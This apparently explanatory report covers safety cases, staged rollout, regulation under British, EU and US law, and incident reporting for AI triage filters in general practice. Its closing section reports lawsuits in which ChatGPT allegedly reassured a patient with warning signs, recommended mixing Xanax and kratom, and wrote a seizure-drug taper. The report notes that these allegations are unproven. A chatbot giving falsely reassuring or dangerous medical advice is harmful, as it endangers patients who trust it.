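A random sample of 1,000 patients sent away includes only about 50 from a group that makes up 5% of them. If reviewers find no misses among those 50, the upper limit on the group's miss rate is still 6%, which is 30 times the overall rate in the example. The service can review more patients from small groups and use the same weights to estimate the overall total. The 2025 NHS 111 study suggests some groups to include. Children under five accounted for 37% of the 493 patients whose urgency the nurses had underestimated, judged by the emergency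 department's standard. Among admitted patients, the odds of possible under-triage were about 70% higher for calls between midnight and 6 am than for the reference period. These odds also varied about 16-fold across the middle 95% of nurses, so a service that still uses human reviewers should sample each reviewer's decisions too.

Alamoudi and colleagues, who suggested the limit of five percentage points between groups, would also investigate any group with a sensitivity below 80%. In their invented example, sensitivity is 90% for White patients in the least deprived areas and 69% for minority ethnic patients in the most deprived ones. With small samples, the five-point limit would raise many false alarms. If a filter has a true sensitivity of 90% in two groups, and the service has 90 urgent patients from each, chance alone will produce a gap of more than five points about a quarter of the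 time. The service could respond to such a gap by reviewing more patients from both groups before it changes the model.

Such comparisons also depend on complete records. In the study by Marincowitz and colleagues, ethnicity was missing for 22% of callers and for 34% of those who died or needed organ support, and the researchers left it out of their analysis of missed cases. A filter could ask patients their ethnicity at the start, but it would have to let them decline and assess them the same way if they did.

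## Safety cases, regulation and staged release

Before a filter starts sending patients away and spot-checks can count its misses, someone has to decide that it is safe enough to use. In England, this decision is based on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### From intended use to remaining risk

A safety case begins with the intended use, such as "sorts written requests from registered adults during opening hours". This wording determines which evidence counts. A test on adults does not show that the system is safe for toddlers, so a practice that lets parents submit requests for their children needs a new safety argument.

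Clinicians and engineers then list the hazards, the ways the system could contribute to a patient's harm. For each hazard, they record its causes, the controls against each cause, the evidence that each control works, and the risk that remains. A named person decides whether to accept that risk. Teams easily confuse hazards with causes. If a patient waits a week with a heart attack because the model misread a symptom, the wait is the hazard and the misreading is its cause. The same hazard may also have causes that a better model would not remove.

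Teams usually rate each hazard's severity and likelihood with labels such as "major" and "very low". These labels can mislead when a system handles many patients. One missed heart attack in 10,000 requests might well count as "very low". But English practices received 8.3 million online requests in October 2025, and a filter with that miss rate at every practice would have missed 830 heart attacks that month. A safety case for a filter should therefore state the expected number of harmed patients as well as the label.

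### A heart attack booked as a routine appointment

Suppose a 58-year-old man types "tight across the chest since this morning, probably indigestion", and the filter offers him a routine appointment in five days. He is having a heart attack and could die within hours. The table lists the main causes of this hazard, a control for each, and the evidence each control needs.

| Cause | Control | Evidence needed |
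|---|---|---|
| The patient leaves out the symptom or explains it away | A compulsory question about discomfort in the chest, arm or jaw, and breathlessness | The share of confirmed heart attack patients who answer yes, with separate figures for women, older people and people with diabetes |
| The model has the symptom but underestimates the urgency | A fixed rule that escalates every "yes", whatever the model proposes | Tests of the rule on every route through the software, and a count of its false alarms |
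| Nobody opens the alert | A named recipient, a time limit and a phone call to the patient | Timed drills in the real inbox at 8 am on a Monday |
| The patient chooses a late appointment | A booking screen that offers no routine slots until the patient has answered no | Attempts by testers to book one anyway |
| A software update changes the result | A fixed version, and a retest before any change | Results on the same cases before and after the update |
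| Every other control fails | Advice to call an ambulance for chest pain, shown before the patient leaves | Interviews the next day, and links to hospital and death records |

Engineers can test the fixed rule completely in an afternoon because it has a limited number of routes. The compulsory question is much harder to test. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of heart attack patients would answer yes, a study needs 29 such patients, all of whom answer yes. They must also answer before they are diagnosed, because a patient interviewed in hospital already knows what the tightness meant and is more likely to report it.

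The evidence for each control has to come from the patients whom the earlier controls missed. Suppose 100,000 requests include 100 heart attacks, and the model escalates 90 of them. In separate tests, the compulsory question catches 80% of all heart attacks, and so does a clinician who reviews the case. Multiplying these rates gives

10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.4 missed heart attacks.

But the controls tend to miss the same patients, as paired red-flag detectors do. If the question catches only six of the ten heart attacks the model misses, and the clinician catches two of the other four, two go undetected, which is five times the number estimated in the safety case.

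Whether two in 100,000 is acceptable depends partly on what happened before the AI was introduced. A practice that reads the oldest form first already misses some heart attacks or responds to them late. The safety case should estimate how many, and include the extra work the new controls create for staff. If 3% of 100,000 patients answer yes to the compulsory question, staff will have to make 3,000 urgent calls to reach fewer than 100 people with heart attacks.

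### England's two standards

DCB0129 covers companies that make health software and DCB0160 covers organisations that use it. Both require a clinical risk assessment. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must maintain safety documents and have a clinical safety officer throughout development.

In the heart attack example, the developer is responsible for the compulsory question, the fixed rule and the booking screen, and the practice is responsible for staffing the inbox and ringing the patient. A developer's safety case may rely on the practice responding within ten minutes, but that control exists only if the practice has agreed to it and has the staff. A practice using Smart Triage can also create the hazard itself by linking an urgent outcome to an appointment the following week.

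NHS England's pages differ on the legal force of the clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as "legally required" for developers. According to the more precise *Review of digital clinical safety standards*, health bodies need only have regard to the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament changed the duty for information standards from "have regard to" to "must comply", with effect from July 2025, and extended it to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects future versions of the two standards to use these stronger powers. A public consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to the review.

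The 2018 versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 are a poor fit for language models. Focus groups NHS England held in 2025 named AI governance, monitoring after launch and interactions between systems among the gaps. In *Version 2 of DCB0129 and DCB0160*, 8fold Governance, a consultancy that sells advice on the standards, cites AMLAS, a method from the University of York, as a reference for machine learning. Under AMLAS, the developer turns each hazard into a measurable requirement for the model, such as the share of heart attacks it must escalate in patients over 75, and must show that the test data represent those patients.

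Medical device companies already follow ISO 14971, an international risk standard, but the AI and Digital Regulations Service, an official advice site, tells them to complete DCB0129 as well. Since April 2026, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a form NHS buyers use, has no longer required the supplier's clinical safety officer to take NHS Digital's training (HTN, *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed*, 2026).

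### Five stages of release

A service can limit how many patients an unsafe filter harms by giving the filter authority in stages. The conditions in the table are examples, and a service should set its own before seeing any results.

| Stage | What patients get | Evidence for moving on | Trigger for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Nothing changes; the filter sorts old requests with known outcomes | At least 299 emergencies with no misses, and separate results for each major hazard | A missed emergency with an obvious red flag |
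| Silent running | Usual care; staff don't see the filter's answer | Sensitivity on live requests as high as in the test | Results clearly worse than in the test |
| Full clinician review | A clinician confirms each disposition | Reviewers catch the planned share of test cases and find few serious illnesses among proposed send-aways | A growing backlog, or reviewers catching fewer test cases |
| Partial autonomy | The filter clears patients without review for a few complaints | Spot-checks and linked records put the upper limit on misses below the target | A control chart alarm, or too few spot-checks |
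| Wider autonomy | The service adds one complaint at a time | The same evidence for each new complaint | The same triggers, or a new model or patient group |

A retrospective test takes few resources and harms nobody, but the old requests contain only what patients told the previous system, so they lack answers to any new questions the filter asks. During silent running, patients can complete the new interview while staff decide from the information they would normally have. The service can then check which patients the filter would have wrongly cleared.

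Silent running creates an ethical problem when the filter flags a heart attack that staff have marked as routine, because the patient should not be left waiting to protect the study. A clinician outside the practice can watch for such disagreements and intervene, as long as the researchers first record both original decisions. The service may also need research approval. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, has asked for more clarity about when work on AI counts as research (HRA, 2026).

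The system can be allowed to escalate patients on its own before it is allowed to send them away, because a patient escalated by mistake still sees a clinician. Permission to send patients away should start with complaints where a short list of questions covers nearly all the dangerous causes and a day's delay is rarely fatal. Headache and chest pain should be added last, if at all.

The stages may take longer than suppliers want. A network with 10,000 requests a month, of which 100 are emergencies, will take three months to see 299 emergencies. If one request in 1,000 comes from a patient having a heart attack, the network will need six months to collect the 59 cases required to show a sensitivity of 95% for heart attacks alone. A single practice with 1,000 requests a month would need five years, so practices have to pool their results.

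The NHS already uses part of this sequence for skin lesions, where hospitals can start DERM with a second read. The national commission on AI in healthcare wants something similar for other products. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* describes the commission's proposed "L plate", named after the sign on a learner driver's car. Health professionals would try a new model under close supervision before wider use.

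### When the supplier changes the model

Many developers build on a language model that another company runs, and that company may replace it. For example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The AMIE clinic study changed models partway through, even though it had only a hundred patients. A safety case covers one version of a model, along with its instructions, thresholds and red-flag rules, so changing any of these can invalidate it.

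The first protection is a contract that fixes the version and requires notice before the supplier retires it. The developer then runs the old and new versions on the same cases and compares them case by case, because an average can hide a dangerous change. If each version misses 50 of 1,000 emergencies, both have a sensitivity of 95%, but the new one may miss 30 that the old one caught. If ten of those 30 are heart attacks that patients described as indigestion, the safety argument for that hazard no longer holds.

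The next step is to run the new version silently beside the old one. Clinicians need to read only the requests that the new version sends to less urgent care than the old one does. If these are 1% of 10,000 requests, reviewing all 100 at six minutes each takes ten hours. The review won't find emergencies that both versions miss, but the update did not cause those misses.

The service also needs a way to roll back an update. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the only safe fallback is clinician review, and the practice must have enough staff for it.

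Regulators want to approve some updates in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the developer states which changes it may make, how it will test each one and what result each must achieve. The commission's sixth recommendation would bring such plans to the UK, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses them, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. They suit a retrained classifier with a fixed task. A plan to "adopt the supplier's next model" is too vague to approve, because nobody can know in advance how that model will behave. The plan would have to rely on its tests, which would need to include enough emergency cases for every major hazard.

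### British device law after the commission

British law treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 derive from older EU directives, which let manufacturers of much medical software declare compliance themselves, without an outside assessor. Lawrence Tallon, head of the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), told the BBC that the framework developed around products such as hip replacements and stethoscopes.

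The MHRA set up a commission to propose new rules. Of the 761 people and organisations that answered its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation* (2026). *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by the trade body techUK, reports that two-thirds of industry respondents thought the framework restricted innovation.

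The commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026, and the government accepted them all on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The recommendations would shift the emphasis from a single check before sale to monitoring throughout a product's life, and would let some products reach patients under controlled conditions while evidence builds up. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the government's acceptance does not immediately change the law. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), a health bill would allow the creation of a licensing system in which the MHRA could assess devices itself instead of relying on outside bodies, but it leaves the details to later regulations.

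The MHRA runs AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and the regulator test AI devices under supervision to find where the rules don't fit. It opened applications for a third phase in October, with themes drawn from the recommendations.

Two of the commission's proposals could matter a great deal for patient filters. One would clarify when administrative tools and some low-risk decision support are not medical devices. A filter that sends a patient having a heart attack to next week's clinic causes clinical harm, even though its supplier might describe it as administrative because it "navigates" patients to appointments. The other proposal would regulate each medical function of a product separately, so an app could need device approval for triage but not for repeat prescriptions.

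### Emergency triage under EU law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter about software than the rules it replaced. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least Class IIa, which requires an outside assessor. The software is in Class III, the highest class, if the resulting decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. DERM has a Class III certificate. A literal reading of the rule would also put a filter for chest pain in Class III.

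The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Its list of high-risk uses includes prioritising emergency calls and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A filter used in a hospital emergency department clearly fits. A general practice form is a less certain case, because most people who fill it in don't have an emergency, although finding those who do is one of its main tasks. The form could still count as high-risk under a separate rule for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessor.

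These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July.

How the EU AI Act classifies these filters remains in dispute. Arnold & Porter report that MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, has warned the European Commission of legal uncertainty for devices that combine fixed rules with AI, as Smart Triage does. A pure question tree like NHS Pathways would probably fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The makers of two filters could therefore have quite different legal duties even if both filters made the same mistake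 about the same patient.

### The American line between advice and devices

US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its advice so that they don't rely mainly on the advice itself. A tool that shows a triage nurse the reasons for its advice may qualify, but a filter that talks directly to patients does not, because its user isn't a health professional. The FDA also doubts that anyone can review advice independently when a decision is urgent.

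In practice, though, the FDA does not intend to actively regulate some patient-facing triage software, even though it may count as a device, because it considers the risk low. The examples in its policy on device software include questionnaires that use signs and symptoms to recommend the most appropriate type of healthcare facility, which is close to the definition of a patient filter. The FDA wrote that example with simple questionnaires in mind, and it may not cover a language model that generates its own questions.

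General wellness products are a separate category. They encourage a healthy lifestyle, carry little risk and make no claim to diagnose or treat disease. A sleep tracker can qualify, but software that decides whether chest pain needs an ambulance can't. The FDA revised its guidance on decision support and wellness products in January 2026.

| | Great Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
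| Status of a filter that patients use directly | Device, if the maker intends a medical purpose | Device, normally with an outside assessor | Device in principle, but the FDA doesn't enforce its rules for some symptom questionnaires |
| Rules specific to AI | Recommendations accepted, law unchanged | AI Act, with the high-risk duties delayed | Guidance, and advance plans for updates |
| Updates approved in advance | Proposed | Possible under the AI Act if the developer plans them at the first assessment | In use |

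### Where a general chatbot falls outside

All three systems give great weight to the maker's stated purpose. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as a product "to support, not replace, medical care", and tells users that it isn't a substitute for a clinician. If regulators accept that description, a company can avoid device rules while patients use its product as a filter. Bogdanovic, a policy intern at the think tank Policy Connect, cites a charity's survey of 2,000 British women in which 9% had asked ChatGPT about a gynaecological concern. A quarter of those, or about 45 women, felt reassured and decided not to see a doctor. They resemble patients whom a diagnostic filter has diverted, but no health service has a record of their decision.

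A disclaimer does not exempt a product from medical device regulation if the product's advertising or design shows a medical purpose, and a regulator could find such a purpose in a health feature that reads laboratory results. When a clinic puts a general model behind its own triage form, the clinic or its supplier has more clearly given the model a medical purpose. Under the AI Act, anyone who adapts a general system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

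According to techUK, suppliers fear that unclear boundaries will unintentionally bring general-purpose AI under medical device law. But exempting a product because it also does other tasks, such as writing emails, would leave its medical function, the most dangerous one, unregulated. Regulating each function separately seems better, though a chatbot that answers any question has no clear boundaries between its functions.

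### Reporting a missed emergency

British clinicians and patients can report a faulty device to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that many clinicians do not know the scheme covers AI. The commission's call for evidence found wide support for a central system for AI incidents, and the commission recommends standardising how organisations report and share safety information.

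British and EU rules give manufacturers up to 15 days to report most serious incidents and ten to report a death. US rules usually allow 30 days. These periods start when the manufacturer learns of the incident. The manufacturer of a patient filter may never learn of it, because the hospital that treats a patient's heart attack doesn't know that the filter offered the patient a routine appointment four days earlier.

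A hospital could close part of this reporting gap by asking every patient with a heart attack, stroke or sepsis whether they had contacted any service, including a chatbot, in the previous week. The practice or company could then find the transcript and report the case. Finding deaths at home would still require linking patient records to death records. Because harm can go unreported, a low number of reports is weak evidence of safety, and a supplier with good follow-up may report more incidents than a less safe supplier that does not follow up its patients.

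### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Three 2026 lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court accuse OpenAI of harming adults through medical advice from ChatGPT. The allegations have not been proven in court.

The case closest to a patient filter is that of Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor. According to Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), GPT-4o told him that his dizzy spells were not yet serious and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. When he reported tenderness in his groin, the chatbot allegedly called it "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his existing health complaints. Hours later, on 13 July 2025, he had a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs from blood clots. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused it.

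The complaint also alleges that disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer. In October 2024, the chatbot told him to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh. By the following spring, it was writing him treatment plans. If that is accurate, a test that uses single messages, as most published triage tests do, would not have detected the change.

Winters claims that OpenAI failed to warn him and practised medicine without a licence. He also relies on a California law that bars AI from implying it holds a healthcare licence, but his complaint dates that law to January 2026, almost six months after his embolism. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes the suit as reportedly the first of its kind and reports OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is not a doctor.

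The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI in May over ChatGPT's advice on mixing substances. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports their allegation that the chatbot "actively recommended" combining Xanax and kratom on the day he overdosed. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the conversations took place on a version that is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026).

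The third suit, filed on 27 October, concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o wrote a schedule that cut her seizure medicine from 400 milligrams a day to nothing in about 25 days. She died around 12 February 2026. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that, by The New York Times' count, she voiced concern about the taper at least 158 times. It also reports that the chatbot allegedly reassured her in some exchanges when it should have urged immediate care.

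Her parents' lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but give less authority to the guidance on medical advice. They argue that the company therefore knew how to build a firm barrier, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said its newer models are better at recognising situations that may need urgent attention.

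These cases may clarify what a company owes people who use a general chatbot for health. They will be less informative about a filter that a health service has chosen, where the practice, the reviewing clinician, the developer and the model's supplier could all share the blame. In the commission's call for evidence, 77% to 88% of respondents in each group considered the UK's liability framework insufficient or full of significant gaps. The commission recommends that contracts assign responsibility for each risk control. That would help a practice recover money from a supplier, but a contract between two companies doesn't limit what an injured patient can claim from either. According to *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), a draft bill in Utah would set out when developers, doctors and healthcare organisations are liable for AI errors.

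### Good process or better outcomes

People who work with DCB0129 and DCB0160 mostly want to keep them. All 11 of NHS England's focus groups supported mandatory standards and concluded that no existing alternative could replace them. NHS England credits the standards with identifying clinical risks and supporting the safe introduction of electronic records, but its review gives no figures for harm prevented.

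The main argument for assuring the process is that outcome data arrive too late. To show that a new control cuts missed heart attacks from two to one per 100,000 requests, a trial would need about 2.4 million requests in each group. No practice can wait for such a trial before adding a compulsory question about chest pain. In a morning, a hazard workshop can find a fault such as the late booking slot before it affects any patient.

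Critics can reply that a product with a complete safety case may still be dangerous. In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard and become a paperwork exercise. The NHS focus groups found the NHS's own checks on compliance insufficient, so some safety cases may get little outside scrutiny.

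Sivanathan and colleagues think the evidence on outcomes is far too limited to support autonomous triage. They cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models in healthcare, of which only 5% used data from real patient care, and another review of 4,609 studies, which found just 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data. A safety case can only organise existing evidence. If its figure for a filter's sensitivity comes from written cases with complete histories, documenting the hazards carefully does not make that figure apply to patients who give incomplete histories.

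The two approaches can check each other if the safety case makes predictions. Suppose it predicts two missed heart attacks in 100,000 requests, and linked hospital records then show eight. If the prediction were right, eight or more misses would occur by chance only about once in 900 times. The practice should then return chest pain requests to clinician review and find out which control failed.
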